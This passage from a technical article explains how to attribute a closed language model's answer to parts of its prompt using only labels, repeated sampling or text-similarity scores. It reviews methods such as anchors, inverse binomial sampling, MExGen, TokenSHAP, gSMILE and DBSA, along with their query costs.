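"Mixed" never wins, so a customer who asks why the model didn't give that answer learns nothing from any number of perturbations.

Label-only scores can also jump when the model barely changes. For the empty review, the model gives "positive" a probability of .40 and "negative" .35. If these were .37 and .38, the label would flip and the Shapley values for "positive" would become +1, 0 and 0, so the complaint would lose its entire score.

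### Earlier work on classifiers that return labels

Researchers faced this problem long before chat APIs, because some older classifiers produce labels without probabilities. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) queried the classifier at many points and estimated the probability of a label at any given point as the weighted share of neighbouring points with that label. The explanation is the gradient of this smoothed estimate, the direction in which the label's estimated share changes fastest.

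One test used a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others by four measurements of the flower. The labels were enough to show that the other two species differ from the first in opposite ways, one having smaller petals and the other larger ones.

The width of the neighbourhood matters a lot. In another of their examples, the width that best reproduced the labels gave useful explanations near the boundary between classes, but the explanations were zero well inside each class, where all the neighbours share a label. A wider neighbourhood fixed this, but a still wider one made some explanations point in the wrong direction. Shapley values and LIME smooth in a similar way when they average over many versions of a prompt, which is why label-only Shapley values give information about the complaint that label-only leave-one-out doesn't.

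Even with smoothing, two classifiers that agree on every label get exactly the same explanation, as Baehrens and colleagues note. A model that gave the full review's "positive" a probability of .99 would be indistinguishable from one that gave it .50 if both gave the same labels in all eight rows.

Another response is to ask a question that can be answered from labels alone. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) fits a simple, readable model to a classifier's decisions near one case. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a rule that is sufficient for the answer. An anchor is a set of parts of the text. When all of them are present, the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time (or another threshold that the user picks), however the rest of the text changes. In the review, the praise is an anchor for "positive", because all four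 versions that contain it get that label. In a user study, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people given linear explanations.

An anchor doesn't measure how much the complaint counted against a positive verdict, and it can only explain the answer the model gave. The method also needs that answer to be stable. If the model samples its verdict at a temperature of 1, it answers "positive" only 69% of the time on average across the four versions with the praise, and only half the time even on the full review, so no rule comes near 95%.

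(*Label Forensics* (2025) also works with text classifiers that return only labels, but tries to reconstruct what concept each label stands for. That helps with an undocumented classifier, but it doesn't explain a single decision.)

### Estimating a probability by asking again

When the model samples its answers, the randomness that makes a single label unreliable also lets us estimate an answer's probability from how often it appears. This takes more than one answer per prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, stress that two outputs can differ by chance, so a difference between one answer before a change and one answer after it may have nothing to do with the change. If we sent the full film review twice, the two verdicts would differ about 63% of the time. They therefore draw many answers to the original prompt and many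 to each changed one, and test whether the two sets differ by more than the original answers differ among themselves.

For a one-word verdict, the natural summary is the share of answers that match the target. With $m$ answers and a true probability of $p$, this share is right on average and has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such shares, so its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. For "mixed", with 100 answers to each of the eight versions, this gives:

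| Part | True Shapley value | Standard error | Value divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | +.142 | .020 | 7.2 |
| B (complaint) | +.097 | .021 | 4.6 |
| C (running time) | +.022 | .023 | 0.95 |

So 800 calls are plenty to show that the praise and the complaint both pushed the answer towards "mixed", which the labels alone did not reveal. They are too few to distinguish the running time's effect from sampling noise. Its expected score is two standard errors from zero at about 443 answers per version, or some 3,500 calls, but the experiment would still detect the effect only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 890 answers per version, or 7,100 calls. If the API returned the probability of "mixed", eight calls would be enough, one for each version.

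Large differences take far fewer calls to detect. For "positive", the label-only scores of the complaint and the running time were tied, but their true scores differ by .20. With 16 answers per version, that difference is two standard errors from zero. The number of calls needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large needs four times as many.

Random outputs can also break some of the axioms that make Shapley values attractive, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out. For example, a part with no influence will almost never score exactly zero. The scores will still add up to the difference between the full and empty prompts if the software estimates each version's share once and reuses that number, but generally not if it samples the model again each time a version appears in the formula.

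To interpret an effect of .02, a customer also needs to know how much trivial changes to the prompt can shift the probabilities. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked open models to choose between two flights and read the exact probabilities. Four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from .438 to .531. Five blank lines lowered another's from .915 to .593. Resending the same prompt can't reveal this sensitivity, because the distribution changes only when the text changes. Deleting a sentence can also change the spacing and layout, so an effect confirmed over thousands of calls might come from a leftover blank line.

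### When the target never comes up

Repeated sampling also can't show whether a target that never appears in $m$ answers has zero probability or just a small one. The 95% upper limit is about $3/m$, because a word with probability $3/m$ would have roughly a 5% chance of never appearing. After 100 answers without "mixed", the customer knows only that its probability is probably below 3%.

If a label never appears in the sampled answers, its estimated probability is zero. As with a token missing from a top-k list, this hardly matters on the probability scale, but on the log scale the estimate is minus infinity. With 100 answers per version, there is a 46% chance that "mixed" never appears for at least one of the eight versions of the review.

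The usual repair is smoothing, which adds a small number to the counts. With $h$ matches, one common version is

$$\log \frac{h+1}{m+1}$$

van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, show that this estimate is biased and that no other formula based on a fixed number of samples avoids bias, because a run of misses can't distinguish a rare word from a far rarer one.

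When the true probability of "mixed" is .02, smoothing 100 answers overstates its log-probability by 0.28 on average, and when it is .002, by 1.73. A perturbation that lowered the probability from .02 to .002 would therefore appear to lower the log-probability by about 0.85 instead of 2.30. In the film review, this bias shrinks the praise's Shapley value on the log scale from 1.70 to about 1.50. Averaging over more perturbations reduces the noise but does not remove the bias.

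Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend a different stopping rule, called inverse binomial sampling. Instead of drawing a fixed number of answers, the customer keeps asking until the target appears. If that takes $K$ calls, the estimate is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{k}$$

A match on the first call gives an estimate of 0, and a match on the fourth gives −(1 + ½ + ⅓) = −1.83. The estimate is right on average for every $p$ above zero, and its standard deviation never exceeds about 1.28, however rare the word.

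The rule takes $1/p$ calls on average, so it makes more calls for rare targets. One round over the eight versions of the review would take about 250 calls for "mixed" and leave a standard error of 0.87 on the praise's log-scale score. Sixteen rounds, or about 4,000 calls, would reduce this to 0.22. The method was designed for fitting models of human behaviour, but it needs only a program that produces random answers, such as a closed language model. The search would never end for a word the API never produces, so in practice it needs a cap, which brings back some of the bias.

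### What the calls cost

The cost depends mostly on how much the model reasons, because reasoning tokens are billed as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists $8 and $40. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the cost of the 3,544 calls needed to put the running time's effect two standard errors from zero, assuming each call produces 300 output tokens, nearly all of them reasoning.

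| Model | 200-token prompt | 2,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $60 | $124 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $48 | $99 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning on | $12 | $25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | $0.60 | $1.24 |

This is affordable for a single important explanation, such as one for a disputed medical or legal decision, but far too expensive for a routine check of thousands of answers. If the model reasoned for 3,000 tokens before its verdict, the costs in the short-prompt column would be nearly ten times as high.

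Batching and caching make repeated sampling cheaper. OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, which suit this work because nobody is waiting for an individual answer. With caching, the vendor stores a prompt it has already processed and charges less to reuse it: a tenth of the normal input token price on GPT-6 Astra and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Sampling sends the same prompt hundreds of times, so caching could cut GPT-6 Astra's $124 to about $60, and batching could halve that again. Anthropic also lets customers combine the two discounts. Neither discount reduces the number of reasoning tokens, which soon make up most of the bill.

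### What more samples cannot mend

Sampling works on short answers because they repeat, which long answers almost never do. If each token had a 90% chance of coming out the same, a 50-token answer would recur about once in 190 calls and a 100-token answer about once in 38,000. A perturbation that made the answer less likely would lower these odds further. The customer can instead ask for a one-word verdict, or sort the long answers into a few categories and count those, but the explanation then covers the verdict or category rather than the text the model wrote. Comparing the texts themselves requires a different kind of score.

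Some words may also be impossible to sample. *llmSHAP* describes top-p sampling as restricting the model to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of .9, "mixed" could never appear for the praise alone, the complaint alone, or the complaint with the running time, because more likely words already exceed the threshold. The removed words' probability is redistributed among the remaining words, which makes those words slightly too frequent. Even a million calls would then give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. If the vendor sets the sampling rules and the customer can't change them, zero matches may mean that a word is rare or that a cutoff removed it.

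If users can't change the temperature and it is fixed at 1, repeated sampling still works, because each word's share of the answers estimates the model's ordinary probability for that word. But label-only attribution needs many more answers, because a single answer no longer reveals the most likely word. Finding that word by majority vote takes about 60 answers for the full review and about 1,200 for the empty review, where "positive" leads "negative" by .40 to .35. With that many answers, it is better to use the shares themselves, which contain more information than the most common word alone.

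Raising the temperature would also make rare words appear more often. At a temperature of 2, "mixed" in the empty review would go from a twentieth as likely as "positive" to more than a fifth as likely, and doubling the logarithm of the sampled ratio would recover the original logarithm. Customers can't do this either when the model's temperature is fixed.

Hidden reasoning is a smaller problem for repeated sampling than for returned log-probabilities. Each call generates a new chain of reasoning, so the share of matching answers averages over the chains, as the attribution requires.

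### Published uses of sampled probabilities

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used sampling to measure how parts of a question influence closed models. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose B 30% of the time. The difference of 44 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so a hundred answers per version were more than enough to detect it.

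The main experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sampled 50 answers per question, each after the model had written out its reasoning. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. When the text no longer mentioned the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, while Claude still declined to choose. The effect on the GPT models was large enough to change their usual answer, so labels alone would probably have been enough to detect it, but detecting subtler effects requires comparing the share of samples that gave each answer.

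In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) use sampling for a different purpose, to test whether a particular model wrote a given text. ("Attribution" here means finding the author.) Their test needs the probability of each token given the ones before it. When an API doesn't return these probabilities, they propose estimating them by repeatedly sampling the next token. With 1,000 samples, the test performed almost as well as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings seemed to need more samples.

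This is encouraging for sampling in general but doesn't apply directly to explaining a prompt. An authorship test averages over all the tokens in a text, so errors on individual tokens partly cancel, whereas an attribution subtracts one estimate from another, and the difference can be mostly noise. Sampling each token of a 50-token answer 1,000 times would also take 50,000 calls per perturbation, and the customer would need prefill or an equivalent to fix the preceding tokens.

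### Getting by with fewer calls

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to divide the prompt into fewer parts. Scoring five paragraphs instead of 20 sentences cuts the number of prompt versions needed for exact Shapley values from over a million to 32. Mohammadi needed about 2,000 prompts to divide the credit among eleven edits, and tens of thousands for the words of a 50-word question. Those counts assume exact probabilities, so estimating the probabilities by sampling would multiply them.

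Grouping parts of a prompt changes the result as well as the number of queries. If we treat the praise and the complaint in the film review as one part, we need four versions instead of eight. For "positive", the pair scores +.225 and the running time −.125. The praise and the complaint had the strongest influences when scored separately, +.507 and −.303, but these mostly cancel out in the pair, so the running time looks more important than it did. Mohammadi saw something similar in the flight questions. The share of credit given to the prices and travel times rose when larger groups of words replaced single words, partly because opposite effects cancelled within a group.

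Hierarchical perturbation tries to reduce the number of removals without fixing the groups in advance. It starts with large chunks of text and subdivides only those that seem to matter. *Why did ChatGPT say that?* introduces PIZZA, a tool that applies the idea to language models whose internals are hidden. If one sentence out of 64 determined the answer, repeated halving would find it with about a dozen removals instead of 64. But a chunk containing two sentences with strong, opposing effects could look unimportant at the first step, and the search would never subdivide it.

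Adaptive methods choose each perturbation based on the answers so far. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing sentences like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its method, CAMAB, estimates each sentence's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible weight for every sentence, runs the model on only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and updates its estimates. Over time, more of its calls include the sentences that seem to support the answer.

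On three sets of questions and articles, CAMAB needed up to 30% fewer calls than existing methods to produce attributions of similar or better quality. On two of the three, CAMAB with 40 calls often did better than SHAP with 60. On news summaries, the two methods were nearly equal. In a separate check on 200 questions where people had marked the supporting sentences, CAMAB ranked a marked sentence first 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP.

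Pan and colleagues measured all this with token log-probabilities and left text-only access as an open problem. Replacing each log-probability with a single yes-or-no answer would add a lot of noise and might reduce the savings. The method also tends to stop including sentences that seem to hurt the answer, so it is better suited to finding sentences that support the answer than to measuring how strongly others oppose it.

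The search for anchors already works with yes-or-no outcomes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method builds a rule one part at a time. At each step, it uses model calls to compare the candidate that looks best with the one that could still prove better, and stops when the difference is clear. This avoids wasting calls on unpromising rules, but the resulting anchor only shows which parts of the input are usually enough to keep the answer the same.

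Matton and colleagues pooled answers across questions to reduce the number of samples they needed. They fitted one statistical model to a whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender matters in one hiring question, it probably matters in others, though perhaps in the opposite direction. Pooling therefore gives more precise estimates from fifty answers per question than analysing each question separately would. But it also pulls an unusual case towards the average of its group, which is unhelpful if that case is the one under dispute. They don't report how many calls this saved.

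The customer can also save calls by sending more of them to the versions whose answers vary most and carry the most weight. For the running time's effect on "mixed", more than half the calls should go to the two versions that contain both the praise and the complaint. This reduces the total from about 3,500 to 2,240, though the customer needs a small trial run to learn which versions should get more calls.

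The second applies when a prompt has too many parts to try every combination. Suppose a customer has $M$ calls and sends each randomly chosen perturbation $m$ times. The variance of an average over the perturbations is

$$\frac{m\,V_b + V_w}{M}$$

where $V_b$ is the variance of the true probabilities between perturbations and $V_w$ is the average variance of a single yes-or-no answer. This is smallest when $m = 1$. It is better to ask once about many different perturbations than many times about a few, and a regression such as LIME can work directly with the ones and zeros.

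Every call then gives information about every part of the prompt. If each part has an even chance of being kept and the target appears in 9% of answers, an effect of .02 reaches two standard errors after about 3,300 calls, whether the prompt has three parts or thirty. The approach works only on the probability scale, because a single answer has no usable logarithm. It also loses most of the cache discount, so for a very long prompt, repeating each perturbation a few times may still cost less.

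## Comparing output texts in place of probabilities

Counting how often an answer recurs works for a one-word verdict but not for a paragraph. A text-similarity score avoids this problem by giving partial credit to answers that resemble the original. The experimenter sends each perturbation to the model, collects the new answer and measures how similar it is to the original. That similarity is the value function:

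$$v(S) = s\big(f(S),\, y\big)$$

Here $f(S)$ is the model's answer when only the parts in $S$ are present, $y$ is the original answer and $s$ is a function that compares two texts. The API only has to return text.

### Four ways to compare two answers

The simplest comparison is word overlap, commonly measured by the cosine similarity of the two texts' word counts. If neither text repeats a word, this is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the texts contain the same words and 0 when they share none.

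An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings can therefore be high even if the texts share no words.

An entailment model estimates the probability that one statement follows from another. It works best when run in both directions, because a full answer implies a shortened version of itself but not vice versa.

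The last option is to give the new answer to a second language model and compute how likely that model is to write the original answer. This is fixed-answer scoring with an open model, except that the second model receives the new answer instead of the prompt.

Suppose the model has to summarise the film review in one sentence. In the table, the word overlaps are exact and the other scores are made up.

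| Part removed | New answer | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment, both ways | Second model's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "The film has superb acting and a slow plot" | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 | −0.3 |
| A (praise) | "The film has a slow plot" | .82 | .75 | .22 | −2.0 |
| B (complaint) | "The film has superb acting" | .75 | .70 | .22 | −2.1 |
| C (running time) | "A sluggish movie with excellent performances" | .14 | .90 | .95 | −1.2 |

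Subtracting each row from the first gives the leave-one-out scores. With word overlap, the running time scores .86, far more than the praise (.18) or the complaint (.25), although removing it changed only the summary's wording. The other three methods rank the running time last.

The entailment score for the summary without the praise is .22, the geometric mean of two probabilities. The original summary almost certainly implies that the film has a slow plot (.98), but a slow plot doesn't imply superb acting (.05). Checking only whether the original implies the new summary would have missed the omission.

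These scores also lose some information about direction. No text can be more similar to the original answer than the original itself, so a leave-one-out score based on similarity can't be negative. With probabilities, the complaint scored −.30 for "positive" because it lowered the probability of that verdict. A similarity score can show that removing the complaint changed the answer, but not that the complaint had made the original answer less likely. Shapley values can still be negative, because adding a part to an incomplete prompt may make the answer less similar to the original.

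### MExGen: text scores tested against log-probabilities

The most thorough comparison of these scores comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their method, MExGen, explains answers based on a long text, such as a summary of a news article. They call any function that turns an output into a number a scalarizer, and tested five that need only text:

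- embedding similarity
- BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens by matching each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other
- entailment in both directions
- BARTScore, which is a second model's log-probability of the original answer
- SUMM, a very similar score based on code in the SHAP software library

They compared these with the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens, using models that gave access to the whole vocabulary.

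Like hierarchical perturbation, MExGen scores large chunks first, starting with sentences, and divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues combined this with three attribution algorithms: leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses only about five or ten perturbations per part and removes at most two or three parts at a time. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by varying only a part's near neighbours. For all three, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of parts.

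Only two of the models in the main experiments provided the log-probabilities needed for a direct comparison. DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, summarised 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million, answered 1,000 questions about passages from SQuAD. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each text score's ranking of the parts and the ranking from log-probabilities. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

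| Text score | Summaries, C-LIME | Summaries, L-SHAP | Questions, C-LIME | Questions, L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | .58 | .57 | .39 | .47 |
| Embedding similarity | .58 | .57 | .37 | .46 |
| Entailment | .55 | .54 | .37 | .44 |
| SUMM | .46 | .44 | .39 | .47 |
| BARTScore | .43 | .40 | .38 | .46 |

The text scores agree at best moderately with log-probabilities. They agree much better with one another, with correlations of .68 to .95 for summaries under C-LIME, so they seem to measure something in common that log-probabilities don't.

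Rank correlation may understate the agreement for questions. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scores using cosine similarity instead, the agreement with log-probabilities was .77 to .86 for questions and only .53 to .72 for summaries. A likely reason is that the answer to a factual question depends on a few words, which both kinds of attribution identify, but they rank the many irrelevant words almost arbitrarily. That ranking doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where an answer came from.

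To measure faithfulness, the study removed text in order from highest score to lowest, until a fifth of the tokens were removed, and measured how much the output differed from the original along the way. The area under the resulting curve is larger when an explanation gives the highest scores to the text that mattered most. The study compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls.

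| Data | Model | Graded by | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | log-probability | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | log-probability | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
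| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | log-probability | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | SUMM | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out, which needs the least computation, was never far behind the other two. But each row used the same score to produce the explanations and to grade them. The five SUMM rows therefore compare attribution algorithms and don't show whether SUMM is a good substitute for probabilities.

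A separate test of DistilBART's summaries is more informative because it graded text-only explanations by how much the log-probability fell. Explanations made with BERTScore came closest to those made from log-probabilities, those made with embedding similarity did about as well, and those made with SUMM did worse. Explanations from log-probabilities also did well under every grading score, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available.

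The choice of algorithm can matter as much as access to probabilities. C-LIME with BERTScore could outperform PartitionSHAP with log-probabilities, even when the explanations were graded by log-probability. C-LIME also clearly beat Captum's version of LIME on DistilBART's summaries when both used log-probabilities, the same parts and the same number of calls. A customer with a limited budget should probably remove only a few parts at a time.

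The study also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners to compare highlighted articles. More of them thought BERTScore explained the summary better (57%, against 35% for log-probability), and more preferred it (64% to 31%). The participants couldn't see what had influenced the model, so they could only judge whether the highlighted text seemed to match the summary. A score based on meaning is likely to do well on that, so these results don't show that BERTScore is more faithful.

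These results may not carry over to the strongest closed models. The models with log-probabilities were small even for 2025, and the study used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so each prompt had one fixed answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have a fixed temperature that users can't lower to get greedy decoding, so their answers can vary from call to call.

### TokenSHAP: word overlap

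*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs only text from the API. It sends the model prompts with different words missing. Its value function is the word overlap between each answer and the answer to the full prompt, with rare words weighted more than common ones. A word's score is the average overlap when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

Despite its name, the method doesn't calculate exact Shapley values, even if it tries every combination of words, because its simple averages give all combinations equal weight. For the film review, this produces the same scores as the equal-weight LIME fit, which were close to the Shapley values.

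A bigger problem is that the method needs many word combinations. TokenSHAP always includes the prompts with one word removed and adds a random sample of the other combinations. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's test, the added combinations improved accuracy only once the method sampled about 40% of all those possible. That is around 400 prompts for a 10-word prompt and over 400,000 for a 20-word prompt. With only the one-word removals, TokenSHAP ranks the words exactly as leave-one-out does.

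To test TokenSHAP's scores, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into instructions and checked whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was .033 for TokenSHAP and .019 when they asked a language model to rate the words. Randomly assigned scores should show no gap on average, but they had a gap of .017. TokenSHAP beat the random scores by .016, about the size of that chance gap, so the test is weak evidence that the method works.

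### gSMILE: the distance between words

gSMILE replaces word overlap with Word Mover's Distance. This measure represents each word as a point in an embedding space and calculates the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into those of the other. Replacing "film" with "movie" is a short move, while replacing it with "surgery" is a long one. gSMILE then fits a weighted linear regression to the distances, as LIME does.

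Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, tested gSMILE on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their main test used ten prompts and variations of them, with 64 perturbations each, and compared the words' scores with labels marking the important words. For "What is the meaning of life?", the labelled words were "meaning" and "life". The probability that a labelled word scored higher than an unlabelled one was .88 for Claude 2.1 and .84 for each of the other two models.

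This shows that the explanations look sensible, but not that they are correct. If a model relied on an odd word, a faithful explanation would score badly on this test. Dehghani and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" correlation of .994, but it compares the three models' explanation scores with their accuracy on published benchmarks. With only three models, two of which tie on the explanation score, a high correlation is easy to get. It also has little to do with whether an explanation identifies what influenced a particular answer.

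The results on how well a linear regression fits are more useful. For the question about the meaning of life, the regression explained about 70% of the variation in the distances with 32 perturbations. With 256, it explained 43% for GPT-3.5, 27% for Claude 2.1 and 24% for Llama 3.1. The fit with 32 was probably closer because a regression can fit a small number of points well by chance. The separate effects of individual words therefore explained less than half of how much the answers changed, at least for this prompt.

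Irrelevant changes to the prompt also altered the attributions. Dehghani and colleagues added a token to the end of each prompt and compared the sets of important words before and after. The overlap, as a share of all the words in either set, averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models.

A prompt with missing words can also cause a completely different kind of response. Dehghani and colleagues warn that damaged or ambiguous prompts can make a model produce fluent but irrelevant text. If the film review lost most of its words, the model might ask the user to send the review. This answer would be far from the original under any similarity score, but the distance is little evidence of what the missing words contributed to the verdict.

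The distance calculation itself adds little to the running time. With 60 perturbations on GPT-3.5, gSMILE took 171 seconds and ordinary LIME took 157.

### llmSHAP: embeddings and fewer combinations

*llmSHAP* uses the similarity between embeddings as its value function. The study tested the method by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asking which disease the patient most likely had. Each symptom was one part of the prompt.

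To save calls, *llmSHAP* offers a sliding window method, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts of the prompt while leaving the rest unchanged. The window then moves along by one part, and each part's final score is its average over all the windows that contain it. With ten symptoms and a window of three, this takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024.

The study compared each approximation with a full Shapley calculation. A version that saved and reused each answer agreed with the full calculation most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and the sliding window was in between. These results help in choosing an approximation, but the study had no independent measure of which symptoms mattered. If the embeddings measured changes in diagnosis poorly, the full calculation and its approximations would share the same error.

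This can happen in diagnosis. "The most likely condition is malaria" and "The most likely condition is dengue" share five of their six words, so their word overlap is .83. Embeddings may separate the two diseases better, but they also represent the rest of the sentence. Asking for only the name of the disease would remove the shared words.

### Separating real effects from chance

When a model samples its answers, a text-similarity score has a bias as well as sampling error. Suppose two answers to the same prompt have an average similarity of .85. The original answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, but if we remove an irrelevant part of the prompt, the new answer will have a similarity of about .85 to the original. Every irrelevant part would therefore get a leave-one-out score of about .15. Shapley values divide this error equally among the parts, so with ten parts each would score .015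 too high.

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), a repeated-sampling test by Rauba and colleagues, avoids this bias. It replaces each word in the prompt with a few close synonyms, one at a time. The example code collects 40 answers per version of the prompt. The method needs only text from the API and a separate embedding model.

DBSA compares two sets of answers using the energy distance:

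$$E = 2A - B - C$$

where $A$ is the average distance between an answer from one set and an answer from the other, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each set. If the prompt change has no effect, answers from different sets are no further apart than answers from the same set, and $E$ is close to zero.

For the film review's one-word verdicts, we can set the distance to 0 for identical words and 1 for different ones. $E$ then equals the sum of the squared differences between the words' probabilities. If we count all the unlisted words as one answer, $E$ is .81 when we remove the praise, .14 when we remove the complaint and .007 when we remove the running time. All three values are positive, although removing the praise made "positive" less likely and removing either of the other parts made it more likely. The energy distance has no target answer, so it measures how much a part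 affects the answers overall, not whether the part supported a particular answer.

A permutation test then checks whether a distance could be due to chance. It mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. After 500 random splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the original. The test requires no extra model calls.

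A companion paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), explains that the test must shuffle the answers, not the similarity scores, because each answer is involved in many scores and so the scores aren't independent. Its version of the test also supports corrections for testing many changes at once. Without a correction, testing 20 irrelevant words at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average.

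Rauba and colleagues tried DBSA on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several small open models. In an example about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. This result is reassuring if the synonyms preserved the meaning, because a diagnosis shouldn't depend on the choice of synonym. But it also means the ranking of those words could be mostly noise.

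The same doubt applies to the study's comparison between models. Rank correlations between the models' word scores ranged from −.07 to .44, with only .14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study interprets these low correlations as evidence that models are sensitive to different words, but noisy rankings would also produce them. Comparing two independent runs of the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

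DBSA also tests something narrower than the removal methods do. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" tests whether the choice of word matters, but not whether the praise does. The method can work with any change to the prompt, so a customer could delete whole sentences instead. Deleting sentences would also be cheaper. At 40 answers per version, testing 60 different words with three synonyms each takes 7,240 answers, while testing 20 sentences by deletion takes 840.

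### Explaining wording and explaining content

Log-probability attribution explains why the model wrote a particular sequence of tokens, while a text-similarity score explains why it gave an answer with roughly that content. For example, if a prompt's formal tone makes "is suggested" more likely than "we suggest", log-probability attribution attributes the answer partly to the tone, but a good similarity score does so hardly at all.

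The two are closely related. If we average the similarity over many sampled answers, the value function becomes

$$v(S) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid S)\, s(y', y)$$

where the sum covers every answer $y'$ the model might write. If $s$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, this is just the probability of the original answer. A text-similarity score spreads the credit over similar answers, and the comparison model determines which answers count as similar.

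Rauba and colleagues give an example of two answers with the same meaning: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Their word overlap is .60. If we insert "not" before "suggested" in the first answer, its word overlap with the original is .91, so the opposite recommendation scores as more similar than the rewording.

Embeddings handle the rewording better, but two sentences that differ only by a "not" can still have similar embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words. An entailment model is a better choice for these cases because it is trained to recognise contradictions.

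Numbers cause similar problems, especially in long answers. If an answer contains 100 different words and only the dose changes, from 5 to 50 milligrams, its word overlap with the original is .99. The part of the prompt that determined the dose would then score .01, possibly less than a part that only affected the greeting. Customers who care about the dose would do better to extract it from each answer and compare only the doses.

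In other cases, comparing content is an advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show an example in which a news article named the M54 and the summary mentioned a "motorway" instead. MExGen with BERTScore still identified "M54" as one of the most important phrases.

Changing the model used to compare texts can change the explanation. For the same DistilBART summaries, attributions from BERTScore and SUMM had a rank correlation of only .75. The distance formula seems to matter less. Rauba and colleagues found that three ways of measuring the distance between the same embeddings gave similar rankings.

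The customer can test a comparison model on a few pairs of answers before spending money on an attribution. Some pairs have the same meaning in different words, and others differ by a "not", a name or a number. If the pairs with the same meaning don't score clearly higher than the others, the attribution will explain differences in wording rather than meaning.

### Explaining an answer the model never gave

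A customer could also write an alternative answer, $b$, and use it as the reference text, measuring how similar each new answer is to it. The attribution then shows which parts of the prompt move the model's answers towards $b$. MExGen, TokenSHAP, gSMILE and llmSHAP all use the model's original answer as the reference, so their tests don't show how well a customer-written reference works.

For short answers, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the model always gives its most likely verdict on the film review and we want to explain "mixed". The word overlap with "mixed" is zero for all eight versions, as in label-only attribution. With embeddings, if the similarity to "mixed" is, say, .45 for "positive" and .40 for "negative", the Shapley values are +.033 for the praise and −.017 for each of the other parts.

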